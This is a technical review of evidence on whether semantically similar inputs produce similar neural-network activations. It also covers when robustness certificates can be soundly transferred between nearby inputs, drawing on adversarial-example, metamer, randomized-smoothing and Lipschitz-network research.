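Several studies have found that inputs with the same meaning have similar activations in the middle layers of a network. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu et al., 2024) proposes that language models place inputs with similar meanings near one another in a shared space, whatever their language. Wu and colleagues found that equivalent inputs in different languages had similar activations in intermediate layers. They also applied the logit lens, which translates an intermediate activation vector into the words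 it would produce at the final layer. With it, they could interpret the shared space through words of the language that dominated the training data.

They report similar behaviour for images in LLaVA, a model that handles pictures and text, and for sound in the audio model SALMONN. Interventions in English also steered the models' behaviour in corresponding ways on inputs in other languages. This steering is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it indicates that later layers use what the languages share.

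*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* concerns translations. The more recent *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) measured paraphrases within one language and found that the similarity between them is low in early layers and high in central ones. It probably starts low because paraphrases often have different words and sentence structures. Random pairs of sentences had a similarity of 0 at every layer, so the rise can't come from all sentences becoming more similar. The similarity between sentences matched only in syntax hardly changed with depth.

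The same study tested whether shared meaning explains the rise. It computed an average vector for sentences with the same meaning, called a "semantic centroid", and removed the centroid's direction from each sentence's activation vector. The similarity between paraphrases then fell sharply, mostly in the central layers. Removing the centroid of an unrelated meaning reduced the similarity less. This supports the idea that the central layers encode meaning in a form that paraphrases share.

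The pattern is similar for computer code, except at the last layer. *TokDrift* (2025) applied rewrite rules that change how a program splits into tokens but not what it does, and compared Qwen-32B's activations on the original and rewritten programs. The cosine similarity was generally highest in the middle layers and dropped again at the last layer. So the activations of similar inputs don't necessarily keep getting closer through every layer, contrary to what the claim about digits implies.

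*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compared the same word in contexts that give it different senses, such as a river bank and a savings bank. It used three models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The median cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was 0.48 in early layers, 0.55 in middle layers and 0.48 in late layers. These pairs were therefore farthest apart in the middle layers, where paraphrases tend to be close.

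In the late layers, the activation vectors moved partly back together while the models' predictions continued to diverge. The difference between the two sets of next-word probabilities grew roughly exponentially with depth, so closer activation vectors did not mean more similar outputs. The vectors were also still very far apart for verification. If two vectors have equal length, a cosine distance of 0.48 is a Euclidean distance of 98% of that length.

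Many studies of "representational alignment" address a different question from whether similar inputs produce similar activations within a model. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares how different models represent the same material. Two models could place the same sentences close together and the same sentences far apart, even if both placed every paraphrase far from its original. The paper's results are still consistent with early layers responding mainly to the words present. Scrambled sentences aligned almost as well as intact ones at the first layer and then declined with depth, while paraphrases moved closer to intact sentences. The paper's three measures of alignment gave conflicting results on how the gap between natural sentences and inputs stripped of structure or meaning changes through the network.

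### From averages to a particular pair

An average distance can limit how many pairs lie far apart. Distances are never negative, so if similar pairs lie 0.2 apart on average, at most 20% of them can be 1 or more apart. Otherwise those pairs alone would push the average above 0.2. Knowing the standard deviation can tighten the limit. If the mean cosine similarity is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.02, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most 4% of pairs can have a similarity of 0.80 or less. These limits apply to the measured pairs, and extending them to new pairs requires an assumption about where the new pairs come from.

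Neural collapse can look nearly complete even when a few images have activations far from their class average. In the earlier example with class averages of −1 and 1, suppose that 999 of every 1,000 images have activations almost equal to their class average and one lies 3 units away, past the average of the other class. The variance within classes is then about 0.009, and Papyan and colleagues' measure is only about 0.0045. On most of their datasets, they counted the final phase of training from when accuracy reached 99.9%, which allows for one such image in a thousand.

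For a particular pair of inputs, A and B, running the network once on each gives the exact distance between their activations, with a tiny fraction of the computation a proof needs. Averages over many pairs help predict how often that distance will be small, and therefore whether attempting reuse is likely to be worthwhile. These averages have to be measured on the network in question, at the layer where reuse would happen, and with the distance measure the verifier uses, because the results above vary with all three.

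## Where closeness of activations fails

An average distance between activations describes only the pairs used to compute it, which are usually natural photographs or ordinary sentences. Researchers have constructed pairs of images that look the same to people but have distant activation vectors, and other pairs that look nothing alike but have nearly identical ones.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, give definitions that cover both cases. Let D(x) be the class that the network gives to x, and o(x) the class that a person would give. A network is too sensitive if an altered input x* has

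D(x*) ≠ D(x) although o(x*) = o(x).

It is too invariant if

G(x*) = G(x) although o(x*) ≠ o(x),

where G can be the predicted class, the scores, or the activation vector at a chosen layer.

### Similar images with distant activations

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network misclassify it. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On Krizhevsky and colleagues' AlexNet, the typical change per pixel value averaged 0.0065 over 64 photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. For a colour image 224 pixels square, this is a Euclidean distance of about 2.5. Shifting a sharp edge by one pixel produces a distance of 26, about ten times as large.

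If altering an image changes its predicted class, the activation vectors of the original and the altered image must differ at every layer, because identical activations at any layer would lead to identical scores. But a very small difference might be enough to change the class if the original was already close to a class boundary.

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered a source photograph to minimize the distance between its activation vector at a chosen layer and that of an unrelated guide photograph. They changed no pixel value by more than 10 of 255 steps. The altered images still looked like their sources, with little or no visible trace of the guides.

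The main experiment used over 20,000 pairs and the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. In that layer, only 8% of the altered images were closer to their source than the average distance between two images of the source's class. In a smaller test on 100 pairs, the network assigned 95 of the altered images to the guide's class and none to the source's class. In 71% of pairs in a similar test, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images.

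The altered images' activations also passed two tests for being typical of natural images near the guide, so a verifier could not rely on outlier detection to catch them. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a similar shift at the last convolutional layer, where most adversarial images lay close to real images of the wrong class.

Recent systems still have this problem. Some programs estimate where a photograph was taken by retrieving stored images with similar encodings. In *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips* (2026), the five nearest matches for an unaltered photograph often showed the same landmark or place. Small alterations designed to hide the location shifted the encodings substantially, but those made by a competing method, GeoShield, left most of the matches unchanged. The evidence is a set of example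 images, without measured distances.

### How layers amplify rare directions

The norm of a weight matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so if the input to a layer changes by r, the layer's output changes by at most

‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖r‖.

For a chain of layers, the largest possible stretch is at most the product of the layers' norms. Szegedy and colleagues computed a bound for each of AlexNet's eight weighted layers. The last column gives the product of these bounds.

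| Layer | Bound for the layer | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

The product leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which need bounds of their own. Even without them, it would allow an image change of size 2.5 to move the scores by almost two million, which makes it useless as a guarantee. Such a large bound also isn't evidence that adversarial examples exist, as Szegedy and colleagues emphasise, though a small enough one would rule them out.

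The product of the layers' matrix norms can be large even when the network stretches changes very little in nearly every direction. Suppose a network has three layers of 10,000 neurons each. Each layer's matrix triples the first neuron's value and leaves the other 9,999 unchanged, and large positive biases keep every neuron on, so the ReLUs have no effect. Each matrix has norm 3, so the product is 27. A change of length 1 in the first value alone has length 27 after three layers.

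A random change of length 1 is spread over all 10,000 values, with a typical size of 0.01 in each. The first value's share grows from 0.01 to 0.27, and the total length becomes

√(9,999 × 0.01² + 0.27²) ≈ 1.04.

If the suffix is safe for all activation vectors within a distance of 2 from A's, almost every change of length 1 stays inside the safe range, because fewer than one in a billion random changes would double in length. A test with random changes would therefore almost certainly find no exception. But the change in the first value alone produces an activation vector at a distance of 27 from A's, which is outside the safe range.

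The layers amplify this much only because they all stretch the same direction. If the first layer tripled only the first value, the second only the second and the third only the third, the product of the norms would still be 27, but no change could more than triple in length. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that such bounds grow exponentially with depth, while the network may be much less steep around a particular input.

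Experiments on handwritten digits suggest that real networks have rare, highly amplified directions. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, Szegedy and colleagues found changes averaging 0.058 per pixel that made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3, about five times as large as the chosen changes, caused errors on only 5% of images.

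This rarity explains how adversarial examples can coexist with the average-case evidence that similar inputs have similar activations. Szegedy and colleagues suggest that adversarial images may have extremely low probability but lie close to virtually every test image, much as every real number has a rational number close to it. They say they don't know how common such images are. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) also notes that natural images are very unlikely to contain adversarial noise.

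Faulty training can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, because they also exist in networks with random weights, according to work cited in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025). For language models, even a very large Lipschitz bound may be unavailable. Sun, Ma and colleagues point out in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (2024) that the standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

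They propose an average instead. For an input x, they take other inputs x′ from the data and compute the expected value of

|loss(x) − loss(x′)| / dₖ(x, x′),

where the loss measures the network's error and dₖ is the distance between the two inputs' activations at layer k. The average deliberately gives little weight to untypical points. That makes sense for a claim about most inputs, but it would hardly register a direction that ordinary data almost never follows.

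### Unlike images with matching activations

Each of Sabour and colleagues' altered images looks like its source but has activations far from the source's, which shows too much sensitivity. Its activations are also similar to those of its guide, though the two images look nothing alike, which shows too much invariance.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that people could not recognise but that networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. The networks put these images in the same classes as real photographs, which is a much weaker condition than giving them the same activation vectors.

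Jacobsen and colleagues got exact matches in all 1,000 class scores. They built an invertible network, which converts an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. The network classifies the image using only 1,000 of these numbers, which are its class scores. It misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet test photographs, about the same as the standard networks VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet18 (30.4%).

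Jacobsen and colleagues combined the scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the first one's scores. A version of the network trained on handwritten digits had learned to ignore information that was sufficient to classify them. A separate classifier given only the ignored numbers misclassified 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the network itself.

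This result has limited bearing on proof reuse at a hidden layer, because two different inputs to an invertible network can never have the same full activation vector and so match only in their scores. The approximate matches that Jacobsen and colleagues obtained on an ordinary ResNet were also in the scores.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, matched activations at hidden layers. A model metamer is an input whose activations at a chosen layer are nearly the same as those of a natural image or sound. Feather and colleagues started from noise and adjusted it to reduce

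‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the natural input's activation vector and A′ is the metamer's. They kept a metamer only if the match was better than chance on three measures, judged against a million random pairs, and if the network gave both inputs the same class.

The image experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as dog, chair and truck. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw either a natural photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds and then picked a category. They identified natural photographs about 89% of the time or more, compared with 6% expected from guessing. Metamers from early layers still looked like the original photographs, but many from late layers looked like noise, and people recognized those almost no better than by guessing. This happened for all ten standard image networks.

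Recognition also dropped sharply at late layers in two speech networks, when people had to identify one of 793 words. Neither networks trained without labels nor networks trained to rely less on texture did better at their final layers.

These results are direct evidence against inferring similar meaning from close activations, especially in late layers. The activations match only approximately, so the results don't show that every metamer would fall inside a particular verified region. The metamers also come from a search that started with noise, and a user is unlikely to submit such an image by accident.

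### Why networks discard differences

Many layers map different inputs to the same output. A neuron that adds two values gives 4 for both (1, 3) and (3, 1), and a ReLU gives 0 for both −1 and −5. Once two inputs have the same activation vector at one layer, no later layer can separate them. Losing some information this way is useful, since a network that recognises dogs should do so whatever the dog's pose. It becomes a problem when the lost information is something that people use to tell classes apart.

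A network can do this without making any mistakes on its test data. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a task with two classes of points, one on an inner sphere and one on an outer sphere, in a high-dimensional space. A classifier that ignored one coordinate when computing a point's distance from the centre still classified every sampled point correctly. But changing only the ignored coordinate can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer.

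Jacobsen and colleagues blame part of the problem on cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every feature related to it. To test this, they added one pixel to each training digit, at a position that revealed the digit's class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the extra pixel. Those test images were ordinary handwritten digits, so excessive invariance can cause errors on natural inputs when the training data contain a shortcut.

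### How far robust training helps

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels, makes the network much less sensitive to small changes. On the NIGHTS comparisons, DreamSim almost never agreed with human judgments when the images were attacked. The 2025 metric that Croce and colleagues built from an adversarially trained CLIP encoder still agreed with those judgments more than 75% of the time under a larger attack.

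Training with a verifier's bounds can provide a proof of robustness, as it did for the hash network CertPHash (2025). Robust training therefore greatly reduces excessive sensitivity within a stated distance, but these results don't cover larger changes such as a new camera angle.

The evidence on excessive invariance is mixed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that robust classifiers were more vulnerable than undefended ones to edits that change an image's true class but not the network's prediction. The edits stayed within the norm distance that the robust classifiers were trained to protect, as did the hand-edited digits in Tramèr and colleagues' study.

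Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise for every image network they tried it on, while training with random changes of the same size did not have the same benefit. Late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. The 16-way choice probably overstates how recognisable the metamers were, because people can often pick the right category from a badly distorted picture.

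The two findings are compatible because they concern different inputs. Adversarial training trains a network to ignore all changes up to a certain size, including any that turn one digit into another. It also seems to remove some of the odd invariances that make a network treat noise as a photograph.

However, more robust networks don't reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and metamer recognisability, but most of it came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Within a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but the metamers of one were much more recognisable.

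Jacobsen and colleagues tried to reduce excessive invariance by penalising the invertible network during training if the class could be predicted from the numbers it ignored. On ordinary digits, this raised the error rate of a classifier given only the ignored numbers from 0.34% to 27.7%, without reducing the network's own accuracy. On the test with the missing pixel, the same kind of network trained with the penalty still misclassified 34.7% of the digits, down from 57.1%.

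### Consequences for a reused proof

Suppose a verifier has proved that the suffix outputs "dog" for every activation vector in a stored region around the activation vector of photograph A. If the network is too sensitive, the activation vector of a similar photograph B may fall outside that region. A containment check then fails and wastes only time, but copying A's certificate to B without the check may produce a false certificate.

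The verifier has to check the whole abstract state of the input region around B, not only B's own activation vector. In the three-layer example, suppose B's vector is identical to A's and the suffix is safe up to a distance of 2. An input region with a Euclidean radius of 0.1 around B includes a change of 0.1 in the first value, which the layers amplify to 2.7, beyond the safe distance.

A transferred proof remains sound even when the network is excessively invariant. Suppose a metamer of a dog photograph looks like noise, and the abstract state of its input region fits inside the stored region. The network then outputs "dog" for every input in the metamer's region, so the proof is correct, but it certifies a label that no person would give the noise.

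Verifying a large enough input region offers some protection against images like those of Sabour and colleagues. Suppose someone alters a cat photograph by up to 10/255 per pixel so that its activations match a dog's. A region of radius 10/255 around the altered image contains the original photograph, which the network classifies as a cat, so no sound verifier could certify "dog" for the whole region. A sound verifier might still certify "dog" for a radius of 1/255. A metamer made from noise may have no correctly classified photograph nearby, so verification might not expose it even with a large radius.

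Because the proof contains no error, detecting a wrong label requires information from outside the network, such as a person's judgement or a second network. Feather and colleagues found that other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard network, so disagreement between networks could serve as a warning. The warning would be less reliable for Sabour and colleagues' images, because other networks also misclassified 54% of them on average, although usually not as the guide's class.

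## Carrying a certificate over by distance

A certificate for photograph A covers every image within its certified radius. If photograph B lies inside that radius, the certificate also covers a smaller region around B. Transferring the result to this smaller region is sound and requires no assumptions about the images' meaning or the network's activations, because it depends only on the distance between A and B.

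### The basic rule

Suppose a network gives the same class to every input at a distance below r from x, and x′ lies at a distance d from x, with d smaller than r. The network then gives that class to every input within r − d of x′. To prove this, take any y whose distance from x′ is below r − d. By the triangle inequality,

‖y − x‖ ≤ ‖y − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ < (r − d) + d = r,

so y lies inside the region around x.

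If input A has a certified radius of 0.5 and input B is 0.2 away, B has a certified radius of at least 0.3. The certificate for A can't guarantee a larger radius, because a straight line from A through B leaves the certified region 0.3 beyond B, and the class may change there.

All the distances must use the same measure. In a colour image 224 pixels square, which has 150,528 values, changing every value by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 388ε. A Euclidean radius of 1 therefore guarantees the class only for changes of up to about 1/388 in every value, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

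### Radii from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces the radius r from a vote. Let p₁ be the probability that the underlying network gives the leading class to a copy of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and let p₂ be the same probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that the winner of the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

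R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.2816. If only p₁ is known, p₂ can be at most 1 − p₁, so the radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.5 × 1.2816, or about 0.641. An image 0.3 away then has a radius of at least 0.641 − 0.3 = 0.341, by the triangle inequality.

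Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved the same radius in another way that also shows how the vote changes between inputs. If p(x) is the probability of a class at x, then

|σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) − σΦ⁻¹(p(x′))| ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

So σΦ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for any underlying network. The proof fixes p at x and finds the network for which p changes fastest as x moves. In that worst case, a flat boundary separates the noisy copies that get the class from those that don't, and σΦ⁻¹(p) changes by exactly one unit per unit of distance. In the example, σΦ⁻¹(p) is at least 0.341 at B, so at least 75% of B's noisy copies get the leading class.

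The exact smoothing radius at B is therefore never smaller than the one B inherits from A, and it may be much larger. But the inherited radius takes much less computation. Salman and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies to certify one image, while the transfer needs a single distance calculation and gives B's class without running the network. Transfer doesn't add to the chance of error, but if sampling made A's radius too large, every radius calculated from it may be wrong too.

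### Enlarging a certificate with nearby points

Information can also flow the other way, from the neighbours of x to x itself. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022), in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, look for a nearby point x₂ whose certified region completely surrounds the region of the original point x₁. If x₂ has radius r₂, the rule gives x₁ a radius of

r₂ − ‖x₂ − x₁‖.

If x₁ has a radius of 0.5 and a point 0.2 away has a radius of 0.8, the radius at x₁ grows to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At each step, the algorithm estimates the smoothing radius at a candidate point, subtracts the candidate's distance from x₁, and keeps the best result so far. It then moves the candidate in the direction that should increase the result most.

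A second version adds another certified ball on the opposite side of x₁. When two certified regions overlap, they must share a class, because a point in both can have only one class. The network therefore gives that class to every point in either ball, and the new radius is the distance from x₁ to the nearest point outside both. If the balls have radii r₂ and r₃ and their centres lie d₂ and d₃ from x₁, the square of this distance is

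[d₂(r₃² − d₃²) + d₃(r₂² − d₂²)] / (d₂ + d₃).

With both radii equal to 0.8 and both centres 0.3 away, the two balls together give a radius of √(0.8² − 0.3²), or 0.742, whereas either ball alone gives only 0.5. Using more than two balls is impractical because the nearest uncovered points form a ring, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the number of balls needed to cover it grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

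On Tiny ImageNet, the best version increased the radius for more than 80% of images, by about 5% on average. Certifying an image took 0.12 seconds with ordinary smoothing, 1.1 to 2.9 seconds with the one-ball search, and 5.6 to 8.0 seconds with two balls. Cullen and colleagues also report a gain of about 4 percentage points for networks trained to have large radii, but they call it a gain in radius in one place and a gain in the share of images certified in another.

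The one-ball gains should be interpreted with some caution. Salman and colleagues' Lipschitz result implies that the exact radius at x₂ can exceed the exact radius at x₁ by at most the distance between the two points, so subtracting that distance from the radius at x₂ leaves no gain over the radius at x₁. Any improvement must therefore come from sampling, which produces slightly different conservative estimates at different points.

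A search that keeps the largest estimate tends to pick one that is too high by chance. If each estimate has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true radius, the chance that at least one of 100 exceeds it can be as high as 10%. The published pseudocode doesn't correct for this, so part of the gain may come from a weaker guarantee. The Lipschitz result alone doesn't rule out a real gain from two balls.

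A further version uses the limits on pixel values. If part of the ball around x₂ extends beyond the range from 0 to 1, that part contains no valid images, and the nearest valid uncertified image may be farther from x₁ than the ball's surface is. A two-pixel example contradicts Cullen and colleagues' claim that it always is. Let x₁ = (0.4, 0.45), x₂ = (0.5, 0.45) and r₂ = 0.46. The ball extends slightly below 0 in the second pixel, and their formula gives x₁ a radius of 0.45. But (0.03, 0.45) is a valid image only 0.37 from x₁, and it lies outside the ball, at 0.47 from x₂. The certificate supports a radius of only 0.36. The formula needs an extra check that the nearest point on the ball's surface is not a valid image.

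### The same rule at a hidden layer

A similar calculation gives a safe distance between activation vectors. Suppose the suffix has a Lipschitz constant L, measured with Euclidean distance, and gives A's activation vector a margin of m. For a vector at distance t from A's, the list of scores moves by at most Lt. The margin shrinks fastest when this movement lowers the top score and raises the runner-up equally. Each of them then changes by Lt/√2, so the margin falls by √2·Lt. The class therefore stays the same for every activation vector closer to A's than

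m / (√2·L).

With m = 2 and L = 4, the safe distance is 2/(4√2), or about 0.354. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) credit Tsuzuku and colleagues with proving the whole-network version for L = 1, in which an input has a certified radius of ε if its margin is above √2·ε.

Checking that B's own activation vector lies within 0.354 of A's shows only that B gets the same class. To certify a region around B, the verifier must account for every activation vector the region can produce. If the prefix has a Lipschitz constant K, a region of radius ε around B can move the activation vector by at most Kε, so it is enough that

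distance between the activation vectors + Kε < m / (√2·L).

Suppose the activation vectors of A and B are 0.2 apart and K = 3. For ε = 0.05, the left side is 0.35 and the certificate carries over. For ε = 0.06, it is 0.38 and the check fails.

The safe distance shrinks quickly as the suffix gets longer. With Szegedy and colleagues' bounds for AlexNet, a margin of 2 gives a safe distance of 0.354 before the last layer, 0.088 before the last two, and 0.028 before the last three. These distances are not directly comparable across layers, but similar vectors would have to be much closer together at earlier layers to make up for the shrinkage.

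Even where the check succeeds, it saves very little work. Running the suffix on B's activation vector gives B's own margin, which is at least m minus √2·L times the distance between the two vectors. The safe distance calculated from B's margin is therefore at least as large as what remains of A's safe distance at B. A stored region is worth keeping only if it extends well beyond the ball defined by A's safe distance, and that requires a more precise proof about the suffix.

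### Why the rule seldom reaches a second photograph

For the rule to be useful in practice, similar photographs must lie within each other's certified radii. Some distances are easy to calculate for colour images 224 pixels square, with values between 0 and 1:

| Difference between two images | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| Every value is one brightness step higher | 1.5 |
| Two shots of a motionless scene, with independent sensor noise of one step | 2.2 |
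| A full-height black-and-white edge moves sideways by one pixel | 26 |

In 2019, Salman and colleagues' best ImageNet classifiers were correct and certified on 56% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 28% at 2 and 17% at 3.5. Later methods may do better, but sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, we can conclude only that p₁ is above about 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A radius of 26 would need noise with a standard deviation of almost 7 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would leave the image hardly visible.

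Measuring distance by the largest change in any value works better for sensor noise. Between two shots with independent noise of one step, the largest difference is typically six or seven steps, so a certificate with a radius of 8/255 would usually cover the second shot and leave a certified radius of one or two steps around it. But the moved edge changes some values by the full range, so a region large enough to include it would contain every possible image. A network could only be robust on that region by giving all images the same class.

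Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart classes are. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. They compared the smallest distances with the size of the changes researchers usually allow in attacks.

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training images |
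|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. All distances are at least three times the usual attack size. Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust within r. Their construction scores each class by the input's distance from the nearest member of that class, so it requires knowing every possible member in advance.

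These measurements, taken between images with different labels, show that certified radii could grow a lot before the regions around images of different classes overlapped. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between training images with different labels is 0.106, or 27/255, while a demanding query uses a radius of 8/255. Even a radius of 27/255 would not reach a copy of an image with a moved edge. The measurements also do not show how far apart two photographs of the same cat are.

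So the rule is useful for recompressed copies, slightly edited images and perhaps neighbouring frames of a still scene, but not for a new camera angle. Regions defined by a shared activation pattern can cover test inputs that lie much farther apart, because these regions are not balls.

### When the noise level varies by input

The smoothing results above assume that the classifier uses the same σ for every input. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image, so the best σ may differ between images. *Data Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra et al., 2020) proposes choosing σ separately for each input, but the ordinary radius is then no longer valid.

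Suppose each input is a single number, and the underlying network outputs "cat" between −1 and 1 and "dog" elsewhere. At A = 0, the user chooses σ = 0.5. About 95.4% of A's noisy copies are classified as "cat", so the formula gives a radius of 0.845. At B = 0.1, the user chooses σ = 2, and only 38% of noisy copies are classified as "cat". The vote at B is "dog", even though B lies inside A's radius. A's certificate is correct for a classifier that uses σ = 0.5 everywhere, but the user's classifier changes σ between inputs.

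*Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník et al., 2021) shows that small differences in σ can also cause this in high dimensions. With 150,528 values and σ = 0.5, the noise vector's length is almost always within 1 of 194. If σ rises by 1%, the length is almost always within 1.1 of 196. A network could classify every point within 195 of A as "cat" and every point beyond as "dog". The vote would be over 99% "cat" at the lower noise level and over 99% "dog" at the higher one. This network is contrived, but smoothing certificates have to allow for it because they are supposed to hold for any network. A valid certificate is still possible if σ changes slowly enough from one input to the next.

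Alfarra and colleagues fix this by storing certified regions. After certifying A, the system saves A's class and radius. Any later input inside the saved region gets the saved class, whatever its own vote would have been. If a new region would overlap a saved one with a different class, the system shrinks the new region. In the example, B now gets "cat", and A's certificate holds for later inputs.

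However, the answer can depend on the order in which inputs arrive. If B arrives first, it is labelled "dog" with a radius of about 0.6, because 62% of its noisy copies are classified as "dog". A lies within that radius, so it is also labelled "dog", although 95.4% of its own noisy copies would be classified as "cat". The guarantee also requires every running instance of the system to share one store, since two instances that had processed different inputs could return different labels for B.

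### Networks with a known global Lipschitz constant

If a network has a known, small Lipschitz constant over all inputs, a user can certify B directly from B's own margin. This rarely works for ordinary networks, because their Lipschitz bounds are too loose. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) describes a training method that estimates the layers' constants and uses the estimates to keep the network's overall constant small.

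*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead builds the network from operations that never increase the distance between two vectors. The network multiplies vectors by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. It also shifts some values to neighbouring positions in the image and replaces some values with their absolute values. Each operation has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product of these constants is also 1, however many layers there are. Transformers inspired parts of the design, but it omits attention because attention has no simple Lipschitz bound.

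The main difficulty is keeping the matrices orthogonal during training, since an ordinary update would not keep them so. Hu and colleagues multiply each matrix by an approximate rotation at every step. At the end of each pass through the training data, they replace it with the nearest exactly orthogonal matrix, which removes the accumulated error. This took little enough computation to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

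| Task | Parameters | Accuracy | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% at 36/255, 55.8% at 108/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% at 36/255, 28.3% at 108/255 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% at 36/255 |
| ImageNet, trained for a larger radius | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |

The radii are Euclidean and very small. Raising every value of a CIFAR image by one brightness step moves it by 0.217, which is more than the radius of 36/255, or 0.141. The guarantee also greatly reduces accuracy on ImageNet, where even the much older VGG19 classifies over 70% of test photographs correctly.

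A lack of training data may explain part of this drawback. Prach and Lampert constructed classification tasks in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but a robust one requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input values. They also found that more training data reliably improved robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues raised one CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2% by adding artificially generated images to its training data.

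Transferring a certificate is unnecessary for these networks. If A has a margin of m, its certified radius is m/√2. At distance d, B's margin is at least m − √2·d, so B's own certified radius is at least m/√2 − d, the most that transfer from A could guarantee. The single network run that classifies B also gives its radius, so transfer would help only someone who could measure the distance to B but couldn't run the network. Rounding errors remain a concern, as with other verifiers.

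### Proofs about all pairs of nearby inputs

A global robustness proof is meant to provide the same convenience for a network without a small Lipschitz constant. It shows that if an input x has a margin above a threshold τ, every input within ε of x gets the same class as x. The threshold is necessary because any network with continuous scores that uses more than one class has a decision boundary, and two inputs within ε of each other can lie on opposite sides of it. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, τ = √2·ε always works.

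To prove the property for another network, a verifier can analyse two copies of that network at once, giving one x and the other x′, where x and x′ lie within ε of each other. The verifier then looks for a pair where the first copy's margin is above τ and the second copy predicts a different class. Athavale and colleagues verify properties of this kind, with a threshold on the network's confidence, in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024). Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's tool VHAGaR, described in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024), uses mixed-integer programming to search for the lowest threshold at which such a property holds.

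After such a proof, certifying B takes one run of the network and a comparison of B's margin with τ, so A is not needed. But the proof is much harder than a local one. Since x can be any possible input, almost every neuron may be unstable, and the second copy of the network doubles the number of neurons. Exact proofs are therefore realistic only for small networks.

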